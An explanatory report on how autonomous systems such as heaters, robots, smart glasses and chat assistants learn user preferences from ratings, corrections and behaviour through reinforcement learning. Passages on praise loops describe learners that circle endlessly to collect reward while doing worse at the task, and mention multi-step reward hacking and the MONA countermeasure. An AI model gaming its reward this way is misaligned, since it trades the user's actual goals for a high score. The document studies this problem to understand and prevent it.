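# Learning a user's preferences from ratings, corrections and behaviour to guide a system that acts on its own

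## How a system learns from the person it serves

Some automatic systems learn what a user wants from how the user reacts to them. A thermostat can record when somebody turns it up or down, a home robot can record which shelf its owner moves the cups to, and a chat assistant can count the replies that get a thumbs-up. After enough reactions, the system can start to act without asking the user first.

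The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers. Most of the vocabulary below follows the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). In many of the book's examples, the number comes from a regular source, such as the result of a game or the output of a refinery. Here it comes from a person, who may answer rarely, late, or differently from one day to the next.

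### Why not write the rules by hand

There are too many situations for a designer to replace learning with fixed rules, such as 20 degrees by day and 17 at night. Karami, Fleury and colleagues (2016) argue in *User in the Loop* that no designer can specify in advance what every kind of user wants in every situation. Even their simulated home, which is much simpler than a real one, had 1,944 situations, defined by eight attributes with two to five possible values each. With five possible actions, a complete set of rules would have 9,720 entries.

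Few users will enter their preferences by hand. In a paper on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that only 19.4 per cent of occupants actively use their programmable thermostats.

Borrowing somebody else's rules doesn't help much, because people's preferences differ. Ihianle (2026) compared ways of predicting individual participants' thermal preferences in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, and no single learning algorithm or set of inputs worked best for everyone. A person's preferences also change from year to year. A new baby or a bad back can change what counts as a comfortable room, but a fixed rule stays the same until someone rewrites it.

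### One heater, six steps

Take a living-room heater with three settings, 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and a resident who can score its choices out of ten on a phone. At seven in the evening the loop runs like this:

1. Sense the situation. Sensors report the time, the room temperature and movement near the exercise bike.
2. Recognise the activity. Software turns those raw signals into a label, "exercising". Engineers call this activity recognition.
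3. Choose an action. The system compares its estimates for the three settings during evening exercise, and picks the highest, 22 degrees.
4. Observe the reaction. The resident scores the choice 2 out of 10. The same resident might have turned the dial down, opened a window or done nothing.
5. Turn the reaction into a number. A rating is already a number. A turned dial or an open window needs a conversion rule, and somebody has to design one.
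6. Update the preference model. The system lowers its estimate for 22 degrees during evening exercise, and the next decision starts from the changed estimates.

The first two steps produce a description called the state, which contains whatever the system uses to choose. Leaving out relevant information can make the system's estimates wrong. Suppose this resident would rate 22 degrees as a 9 while on the sofa and a 2 while on the bike. If the state includes only the time and the room, the system records both ratings under the same entry, and its estimate falls somewhere between them, which is wrong for both activities.

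An action is anything the system can do in a state, here one of three settings. The reward is the number from step five, which the system tries to make large over time. Some engineers prefer to use a cost, which is a negative reward. The preference model is the learned estimate of how much the user will like each action in each state. For one heater, it can be a plain table. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. One policy is to always take the action with the highest estimate. Another is to take that action nine times out of ten and otherwise pick at random.

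### How one rating changes an estimate

Step six needs only one line of arithmetic. Write s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and Q(s,a) for the current estimate of how well action a goes down in state s. Then:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the resident's rating minus the system's prediction. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that each update corrects. If the estimate for 22 degrees during evening exercise is 5, the rating is 2 and α is 0.5, then the error is 2 − 5 = −3 and the new estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5. A second rating of 2 would lower it to 2.75.

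The best choice of α depends on how stable the person's tastes are. Sutton and Barto show that if α shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the ratings so far, the rule computes an ordinary average. The hundredth rating then closes only a hundredth of the gap between the old estimate and that rating, which is sensible if tastes never change. A constant α gives recent ratings more weight. At 0.5, the latest rating supplies half of the estimate, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. The estimate never settles completely, which Sutton and Barto consider an advantage when conditions change, and they say changing conditions are the more common case.

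With α at 0.5, an accidental rating of 2 moves the estimate halfway to that rating, from 5 to 3.5. With α at 0.1, the same rating would move it only to 4.7, but a real change of taste would take far longer to register.

### Trying things the user has not asked for

Suppose the heater's factory-set estimates of the resident's ratings were 5 for 22 degrees, 4 for 20 and 3 for 18. The bad rating lowers the estimate for 22 to 3.5, so the next evening the system sets 20. The resident finds that tolerable and rates it 5 twice. From then on, 20 always has the highest estimate, so the system never sets 18, which the resident would have rated 9.

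The remedy is exploration, in which the system occasionally takes an action that does not look best to find out how good it is. The simplest method is to choose at random a small share of the time. Karami and colleagues used 10 per cent in their simulations. Sutton and Barto compared programs with and without exploration on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten possible actions and 1,000 choices per run. A program that always took the best-looking action found the best one in only about a third of the problems. It averaged about 1 point per choice, where roughly 1.55 was possible. A program that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action, but could never pick it more than 91 per cent of the time because it kept making random choices even when there was nothing left to learn.

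Those test problems don't include a person who is bothered by the system's experiments. In a house, each experiment may leave the resident in a room that is too cold for an evening, and a resident who goes through enough of these experiments will switch the system off.

The system needs to explore because it learns during use, which is called online learning, and each decision affects what data it gets next. The heater, for example, has ratings only for temperatures it has set. A program that learns once from a fixed file of examples doesn't need to explore, because someone else has already chosen the examples.

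### When one choice changes the next

So far, each evening has been separate, with one setting, one rating and one update. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player faces several levers with unknown payouts, and pulling one doesn't affect the others. If the player also sees a description of the situation before each pull, as the heater does, the problem is called a contextual bandit. Picking the colour of a night light comes close to this, because tonight's colour does not limit tomorrow's.

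Heating is different, because a house stores warmth. Liang and colleagues model the indoor temperature as a weighted average of the temperature a moment ago and the temperature the house would eventually reach under the current weather and heating. The building's time constant determines how slowly the indoor temperature changes. They use 16.5 hours and cite 15 to 55 hours as typical for homes. At 16.5 hours, with the heating off and the weather steady, about 78 per cent of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature remains after four hours, so a heating decision made at two in the afternoon still affects the temperature at six.

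A Markov decision process is a problem in which actions change later situations and, through them, later rewards. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a heater, the state must include the current indoor temperature.

A bandit learner and a learner built for a Markov decision process (MDP) can learn different behaviour from the same rewards. For example, a house may be empty at five o'clock, with the resident due at six. Heating it at five uses electricity and benefits nobody yet, so the reward is −1; leaving the heater off gets 0. At six the resident walks into a warm room (reward 8) or a cold one (reward 2). The bandit learner compares only −1 with 0, so it never preheats. The MDP learner also counts later rewards, usually multiplied by a discount factor γ just below 1 for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, preheating is worth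 −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and leaving the heater off is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The update rule has the same form for both learners, but the target changes from the reward alone to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

That capability requires more data, since the system has to learn how situations follow one another as well as what the user likes. The bandit is the better option when choices barely affect each other.

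Liang and colleagues built their controller as a full Markov decision process. Every 15 minutes, the controller switches the heating or cooling on or off. Its state includes indoor and outdoor temperature, the time, the electricity price and, in most versions, whether anyone is home. The state also includes four hours of the occupants' overrides, coded 1 for switching the unit on, −1 for switching it off and 0 for leaving it alone. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of discomfort, measured by overrides, and money spent on power.

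The test was a simulation in which a formula decided when the occupant overrode the controller. An override was possible only when someone was home and the controller had made the wrong choice. Its probability then grew with the square of the distance from 22 degrees, from one in four at 1.5 degrees to certainty at three. On average, the temperature was more than three degrees from 22 for 10.24 per cent of the occupied time under the learned controller, compared with 3.13 per cent under a plain rule that held 22 degrees whenever anyone was home. The typical distance from 22 degrees was 1.82 degrees for the learned controller and 0.49 for the rule.

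Liang and colleagues write about maintaining or enhancing comfort, but judged on temperature alone, these figures don't support that. The comparison puts the learner at a disadvantage, though, because its figures average over many runs, including some weighted heavily towards cheap electricity, and because it had only overrides to learn from, while the rule was set to 22 degrees from the start. A resident who can name one temperature and stick to it probably doesn't need a learning system for comfort, so the case for learning depends on residents who can't.

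### Three kinds of feedback, and a muddle of names

The resident could react to the heater's choice in several ways, each giving the system different information. From a score of 2, the system learns that 22 degrees was a poor choice, but not what would have been better. If the resident turns the dial down to 18, the system learns that too. If the resident opens a window, the room may be too hot, or they may be letting out smoke from cooking.

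Researchers divide user feedback into "explicit" and "implicit", but they disagree about which signals belong in each category. Mezhoudi and Vanderdonckt, who work on interfaces that adapt to their users, complained that the field had no agreed terminology for feedback. Rashidi (2007), in *Smart home adaptation based on explicit and implicit user feedback*, counted ratings, requests and direct manipulation as explicit, and changes in a resident's daily routine as implicit. Karami and colleagues first classify changing a device by hand as implicit feedback, but later in the same paper they classify it as explicit and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as implicit. Their reason for the second version is that when someone switches a light back on, it is clear which action they are responding to, whereas a thumbs-down could refer to any of several things the house has just done.

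Researchers define implicit feedback in different ways. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chat assistant on heart emojis. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they call the heart an implicit signal, even though a user has to press and hold a reply and then select the heart. They were probably contrasting it with the ratings of paid annotators, who judge replies against written guidelines. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) report a definition under which the heart would be explicit. By that definition, explicit feedback is what a person gives consciously and a reward model can use directly, while implicit feedback is what the system has to work out from things like facial expressions.

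The labels are therefore an unreliable guide to the literature, so from here on this report defines its terms by what the user was trying to do. Explicit feedback is a signal the user gives to judge the system, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a heart. A correction is a change the user makes to what the system did, such as resetting the heater or editing a draft. It fixes the result and also informs the system. Implicit feedback is approval or disapproval that the system infers from behaviour with some other purpose, such as opening that window or stopping a video early.

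## Turning ratings and corrections into a reward

Explicit feedback and corrections reach a system as scores, button presses and turned dials, and a designer has to convert each of them into a number. Every conversion throws something away. Take the resident who finds the living room at 22 degrees and would rather have 18:

| What the resident does | What the system records | What the record leaves out |
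|---|---|---|
| Scores 22 degrees 2 out of 10 | 2 | Which setting would be better, and what a 2 means to this person |
| Presses thumbs-down | −1 | How bad it was, and which setting would be better |
| Reports liking yesterday's 20 degrees more | 20 ranks above 22 | Whether either setting is any good |
| Turns the dial to 18, which the system logs as a complaint | −1 | The direction and size of the change |
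| Turns the dial to 18, which the system keeps as a better answer | 18 ranks above 22 | Why the resident wanted 18 |

### Scores and comparisons

People use rating scales differently. Suppose two residents share the heater. One scores 18, 20 and 22 degrees as 9, 8 and 7, while the other scores them as 2, 5 and 10. If the system adds up the scores, 22 degrees wins with 17 points against 11 for 18 degrees, mostly because the second resident uses more of the scale. A common remedy is to stretch each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. Then 18 and 22 degrees each total 1. But the stretching assumes that both residents care equally about the temperature, and the first may find all three settings pleasant.

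Comparisons avoid the scale altogether, since the user only picks the better of two options. To turn picks into numbers, engineers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden value r, and the probability that the user prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 18 degrees has a value of 2 and 22 degrees a value of 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 per cent, that the resident picks 18. In practice the system infers the values from the picks. If a resident picks 18 over 22 on nine evenings out of ten, the estimated gap is about 2.2.

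The formula depends only on the gap between the two values, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the system can't tell whether the user chose between two good settings or two awful ones. Under the formula, inconsistent choices also imply that the options are close in value. If the resident picked 22 on the tenth evening by accident, the estimated gap comes out too small. Comparisons work better for email drafts, which a user can read side by side, than for room temperatures, which take an evening each to try.

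### Predicting the judgement

Once the feedback is a number, the simplest plan is to learn to predict it and choose the action with the highest prediction. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method called TAMER that works this way. A person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER shifts its prediction towards each signal, like the heater in the previous section.

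TAMER uses a reward model instead of a table of estimates like the heater's. The model uses features of the situation to predict the feedback a new action would receive, so praise for one action also raises the predictions for similar ones. When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left. When actions come too fast for anyone to judge individually, TAMER spreads each feedback signal over the last few actions.

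Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, their programs cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best early performer among the other methods Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods ended up far ahead of TAMER, with one reaching 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get it to play any better, and a program that aims only at its trainer's approval has no way to improve once the feedback stops.

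TAMER made no random choices in these tests. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer makes it explore, by criticising a bad action until its predicted rating drops below that of the next one. This works if the trainer knows what is possible and keeps criticising until the system does it. The resident who settled for 20 degrees, and so never felt 18, would have been a poor trainer.

### Praise as something to collect

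TAMER maximises only the judgement of the next action, so the discount factor γ from the previous section is 0. Treating the judgements as ordinary reward and maximising their total over time can fail badly.

Suppose a home robot's owner gives it +1 for putting a cup on the shelf and −0.5 for taking one down without being asked. A robot that maximises its total reward can repeatedly take a cup down and put it back, gaining 0.5 each time. TAMER would leave the cup on the shelf as long as any other action had a better predicted judgement than −0.5.

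People do give feedback like this. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). One six-step route led up the path and then back through the garden to the start. Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave that loop more praise than punishment, for an average total of +1.20.

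If that praise were spread evenly, it would come to 0.2 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, walking the loop forever gives a total reward of 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, while the last step through the door can give at most 1, so a dog that maximised its total reward would never go in.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people give a treat to tell the learner that its step was right, and expect the learner to take it that way. Seventeen of the trainers fitted this description closely. Another 17 praised any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog that wanted only praise could keep collecting it by walking back and forth. Only one trainer gave feedback that suited a learner that tries to maximise its total reward.

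The loops also appear when a program receives the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to get out of a valley, and had a second program maximise the predicted praise. With no discounting of future praise, all 19 versions got the worst possible score, and the five that Knox and Stone watched went round in circles. The programs collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. The trainers had worked with a short-sighted learner and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained programs with five different discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop whose total praise was positive.

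Both tasks end when the learner reaches a goal, which also ends the praise, whereas a heater's job continues. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found that letting the task continue after the goal reduced the problem, and in some cases removed it. They then successfully trained a far-sighted learner from human feedback, which they describe as a first. The learner had trouble again when it updated its estimates mainly for situations close to its current one. They expect programs for more complex problems to update this way.

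Short-sightedness also has a drawback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, points out that it leaves the user to work out which actions will bring later benefits and to prevent long-term harm. A TAMER heater would preheat an empty house only if the resident thought to praise it for doing so. Some researchers now accept this drawback deliberately to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a program takes several steps to earn a high score in a way its designers did not want. The method in *MONA* (2025) trains a program to maximise only the reward for its next action, but bases that reward on an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead.

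### Praise for getting better

People also use the reward button in ways its designers did not plan, such as to encourage the learner. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot cook to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. The robot treated these as ordinary reward, with a discount factor γ of 0.75, and all but one of the trainers succeeded. On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards from the first quarter of the session, well before the robot performed well. In interviews, several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement.

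Trainers could also attach a reward to a particular object. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The program could not process rewards as hints, so it credited the reward to whatever had just happened. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could take guidance, and its learning improved on several measures.

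People judge an action against what the learner usually does, which is a deeper problem for any method that tries to predict a fixed judgement. Knox and Stone guessed in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the program improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the idea with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing a patch of green. Every trainer saw the dog take the same safe but slow route in the third round. The trainers differed only in what they had seen in the first two rounds, when the dog either walked straight through the green, took the slow route, or took the best one.

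People praised or criticized the same first step of that slow route depending on how their dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the slow route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

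A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is how well things go after action a in state s, and V(s) is how well they go on average under the learner's current policy. Suppose 18, 20 and 22 degrees are worth 9, 5 and 2 to the resident. If the heater nearly always picks 22, V is about 2, and switching to 20 has an advantage of about +3. Once the heater has learned to pick 18, V is about 9, and switching to 20 has an advantage of about −4. A resident who praises the first switch and complains about the second is therefore being consistent.

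Their algorithm, COACH, keeps no estimate of how good each action is. It stores a policy, with a probability for each action, and uses the feedback f to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, f can be only −1, 0 or +1, so the person can indicate which way to move the policy, but not how far.

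COACH handles fading praise better than TAMER does. As an action becomes routine, its advantage shrinks to zero, so when the trainer stops praising it, COACH leaves the policy unchanged. TAMER can lower its estimate of the action when praise weakens. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot trained with TAMER. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward, because the reward was much smaller than TAMER had learned to predict.

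The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three of them and tended to forget what it had learned. This comparison is only a demonstration, since the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which kinds of feedback COACH could use.

The advantage also describes people's feedback imperfectly. It would predict feedback near zero from the trainers whose dog repeated its usual slow route, since nothing had changed, but theirs was clearly negative. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, but was still positive after it had stopped making mistakes. Even so, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, counts the recognition that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward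 as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work.

### What a correction adds

A thumbs-down on 22 degrees rules out one of three settings. Corrections have a much larger advantage over ratings for an email, because a thumbs-down rules out only one of millions of possible drafts. If the user deletes the opening pleasantry and cuts the second paragraph, the system learns where the draft went wrong, how to change it, and one version the user was willing to send.

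The edit still doesn't show why the user made it. The user may want shorter emails, or less formal ones, or may know that this recipient is in a hurry. The second paragraph may also have been false. Each explanation fits the edit equally well and leads to a different next draft.

Robotics researchers met the same ambiguity when people began pushing robot arms around. An ordinary compliant arm gives way to a push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again next time. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as information about what the person wanted. Their robot scores a path as a weighted sum of features, such as the height of a cup above the table and how far the cup tilts. After a push, it works out the path the person seems to prefer and updates the weights:

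new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

If the person presses the arm down so that the cup travels 15 centimetres lower, the weight on height falls and the robot carries the cup lower from then on. In the user study, people put less effort and time into correcting the learning arm than one that didn't learn.

But a person who presses down on a moving arm will probably tip the cup a little as well. The formula can't separate the intended change from the accidental one, so the robot also learns to allow more tilting. A year later, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot infer which single feature the person meant to change and update only that one. People taught it better this way, especially when several features needed changing. However, the robot now updates only one feature even when a push is meant to correct two.

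The size of a correction is often hard to interpret too. Another algorithm, also called COACH, doesn't rely on it. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes this algorithm as using no reward or cost. The person's feedback changes the policy directly, while a second model learns to predict that feedback and sets the size of each change.

For text, a language model can describe the reason for a user's edit. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model compare its draft with the user's edited version and write a short description of the preference behind the changes. To reduce editing on the next task, the model looks up the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them, and adds the result to its instructions. The method led to less editing than the alternatives they tried,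 on both summaries and emails, and a user can read the stored descriptions and fix a wrong one. However, GPT-4 played the user in these tests, acting on a preference it had been given, and real people may edit less neatly.

A description of a user's preferences based on one edit can easily be too broad or wrong. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model refine each description repeatedly and check it against several samples of the same user's writing. They report a 33 per cent improvement in the quality of the resulting text over Gao and colleagues' method.

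In driving and robotics, the usual correction is a takeover, in which a supervisor grabs the controls when the machine is about to make a mistake. The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to copy what the supervisor did at that moment. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that also predicts where the car or robot would have gone over the next several steps without help, and assumes that the supervisor would have preferred the same correction at each of those steps. One takeover then yields several comparisons, covering dangerous situations that the machine never had to enter. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the system learned faster and needed less human help. Predicting too far ahead backfires, because the supervisor's correction is probably wrong for later steps.

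The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained robots on demonstrations, the robots' own attempts, and corrections from remote operators who took over when something went wrong. A learned model estimated the advantage of each of the robot's own actions, meaning whether it had gone better or worse than expected. The company labelled all of the operators' corrections as good. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. Labelling every correction as good also relies heavily on the operators.

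### Counting corrections as cost

Many household and wearable devices use corrections more crudely. They penalise the system for each correction and leave it to find a policy that avoids the penalty, as the Adaptive House did with its light switches in the 1990s. Two recent systems show the drawbacks of this approach in practice.

Weinberger, Cugliari and Le Cain, in *Continuous Learning of Ordinal User Preferences on Wearable Devices*, worked on glasses with electrochromic lenses, which change tint when a current passes through them. The glasses use a light sensor to set one of four tints, from clear to dark. The wearer can override the setting by pressing a button on the frame, and this switches off the automatic control for ten seconds. The state is the sensor reading on a logarithmic scale, the action is a tint, and the reward is −1 if the wearer presses a button and 0 otherwise.

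The tints have a natural order, so Weinberger and colleagues built that order into the policy. The system turns the light reading into a score g and compares it with three ordered cut points τ:

P(tint j or lighter) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ_j − g))

With cut points of 1, 2.5 and 4 and a score of 3, the four tints have probabilities of about 12, 26, 35 and 27 per cent, from lightest to darkest. A higher score shifts probability towards the darker tints. Learning changes the cut points and the score, but as long as the score rises with the light, brighter light never makes the lenses lighter on average. In simulations, this policy learned faster than one that treated the tints as four unrelated options, helped by the fact that the simulated wearers chose tints in the same ordered way.

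Nine people then walked a circuit of about ten minutes four times, indoors and out. After each lap the system updated its policy using trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Two people never pressed a button, and the updates failed for a third. Among the other six, presses fell by roughly a quarter with each lap, as estimated with a statistical model (a slope of −0.28 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.43 to −0.13). There was no control group, so the wearers may have got used to the tints or tired of the buttons, and Weinberger and colleagues do not claim that the learning caused the drop.

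The updates failed for one wearer. In bright light the glasses went to the darkest tint, and the wearer pressed six times to compare all the tints before returning to the darkest. The system was penalised repeatedly even though it had made the right choice. Weinberger and colleagues suggest basing the penalty instead on the distance between the tint the system proposed and the one the wearer ended up with, which here would have been zero.

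*Reinforcement learning adaptive fuzzy controller for lighting systems* (Vashishtha, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sets the lights in a mock-up aircraft cabin based on the outside glare and the passenger's age, activity and body clock. It starts with 180 hand-written rules in fuzzy logic, which lets a situation belong partly to several categories. For example, a passenger near 40 counts partly as "20–40" and partly as "40–60", and the system sets the brightness to a weighted average of the matching rules' outputs. When the passenger adjusts the light, the system counts the adjustment as negative reward and shifts the rules, but the reward doesn't show whether the passenger wanted more or less light.

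A penalty alone doesn't show whether the light is too bright or too dark, so Vashishtha and colleagues keep a separate table of estimates for each. Their reward formula, which is stranger than their description of it, depends on the passenger's preferred brightness minus the system's brightness, so it is negative when the light is too bright and positive when it is too dark. A learner that maximised this reward would turn the lights off. The formula makes more sense as a signed correction that pushes the rules up or down.

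Eighteen people tried the starting rules, but the paper demonstrates learning with only one participant in each of three situations. In the first, the system began at a brightness of 75 and the passenger wanted about 62. It reached that level after 48 to 136 trials, depending on the step size. According to the paper's text, the fastest setting was about 22 per cent ahead of the slowest, but its table implies about 65 per cent, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Still, that is a lot of trials for one passenger in one situation, given that the first adjustment already showed the preferred brightness. The system could have stored 62 and started there next time, using the fuzzy rules to apply part of the change to similar situations.

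## Reading approval from what people do

Ratings and corrections take effort, and most users don't give them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a finding that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But nearly everyone does something after the system acts, such as watching or stopping a video, buying a pair of shoes or closing the page, or asking a new question or repeating the old one.

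Using such behaviour as a reward takes four steps. For a kitchen speaker that picks the music, the designer first chooses an act the speaker can detect, such as skipping a song. The designer also needs a reason to think the act tracks liking, such as that people skip songs they dislike. The next step is to assign numbers, perhaps 0 for a skipped song and 1 for one that plays to the end. Finally, the designer should ask some listeners to rate the songs and check that their ratings agree with the numbers.

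The reason for treating a behaviour as approval is usually the weak point. A listener may let a song play to the end because they like it, or because their hands are too busy to skip it. Comparing the behaviour with ratings shows how often the reason fails, but only for the people and setting tested.

### Choosing, finishing and taking the usual time

In 2024, a robotics team carried out all four steps with Mini, a desktop robot that offers older people entertainment and mental exercise. Its 15 activities for this test included landscape photos, film trailers and Spanish rock, plus two that the team expected people to dislike, noise and photos of sad moments. Twenty-four university students first rated every activity from 0 to 5 in an online survey. Each student then had at least five 20-minute sessions with the robot over four weeks. Before each activity, either the student or the robot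 was picked at random to choose it.

The team split the students into three groups of eight. For the ratings group, the robot asked for a score from 0 to 5 after every activity. For the behaviour group, it never asked, and used this formula instead:

reward = 2 × (user chose it) + 2 × (finished) + (normal duration)

Each term in brackets is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A duration counts as normal if it is within one standard deviation of the average for all participants. For the combined group, the robot asked for a rating about half the time and averaged it with the formula's result. The rest of the time it used the formula alone.

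The robot updated its estimates with the rule from the first section, with α at 0.5. Every estimate started at 5 so that the robot would try everything. The team then compared the final estimates with the survey using root-mean-square error and rank correlation. The root-mean-square error is the typical gap between an estimate and the student's survey rating, with extra weight on large gaps. The rank correlation compares only the order of the activities. It is 1 if the two orders match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

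| | Ratings | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all activities | 1.355 | 1.662 | 0.772 |
| Error, photos | 0.86 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Error, videos | 1.32 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| Error, music | 1.63 | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| Rank correlation, all activities | 0.567 | not significant | 0.811 |
| Rank correlation, photos | 0.826 | 0.462 | 0.850 |
| Rank correlation, videos | 0.594 | 0.123 | 0.779 |
| Rank correlation, music | 0.542 | −0.028 | 0.817 |

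Behaviour alone did badly. For music, the order it produced was no better than a shuffle.

The formula is part of the problem. Suppose the robot picks a student's favourite music, and the student listens happily to the end. The reward is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 out of 5. Three such plays lower the estimate from 5 to 4, then 3.5, then 3.25, although the student would have given full marks each time. A student who sits politely through the noise also produces a 3. The formula therefore mixes who chose the activity with how much the student liked it. A robot that made all the choices could never score above 3, however well it chose, which is a drawback in a system meant to act on its own.

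Somebody who picks Spanish rock from a menu probably prefers it, at that moment, to the other options. But the formula adds this comparison between activities to the score as if it were enjoyment. The duration term probably contributes little, since a slideshow lasts 40 seconds for everyone who finishes it.

The combined group's result is harder to explain, because its error was little more than half the ratings group's. The ratings group kept answering much the same question as in the survey, so its estimates should have ended up close to the survey ratings. The combined group answered that question half as often, and the robot mixed the answers with a formula that tracked very little on its own.

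The starting value may partly explain the results. An activity that nobody played kept its starting estimate of 5, whatever the student thought of it. One that a student would honestly rate 1 would have an estimate of 3 after one rating and 2 after two. The error therefore depends on how often each activity came up, as well as on the quality of the feedback. With eight people per group, one or two unusual students could also shift the averages a lot. The team concludes that combining the two kinds of feedback works best, which may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

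The team also found no significant difference between the groups in how long people used the robot, and suggested that students didn't mind rating every activity. But the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been significant.

### What the next message gives away

Chat assistants have a richer source of implicit feedback because users reply to their answers. A user who writes "make it shorter" mainly wants a shorter answer, but the message also shows that the last one was too long.

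In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of the messages opened a conversation and 40 per cent made a new request. In 26.5 per cent, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and in 4.8 per cent the user repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. A system that learned only from praise would miss most of the feedback users give, since retries with feedback are about 21 times as common as praise.

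In the first method, when a user asks for something better, the model rewrites its earlier answer using their feedback. The two answers form a pair, with the rewrite marked as better. The second method also works when the user gave no feedback. A language model summarises the user's past conversations into a short description of their preferences. The assistant then writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them against that description, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

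Both methods train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section and treats an answer's value as proportional to how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability.

Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons, the model trained on rewrites won 52.0 per cent, and the model trained on scores based on the user's description won 51.3 per cent. In a separate test, ten people judged 50 answers each and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time.

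However, the users' feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points gained. A model that rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback, but was otherwise trained in much the same way, still won 46.3 per cent.

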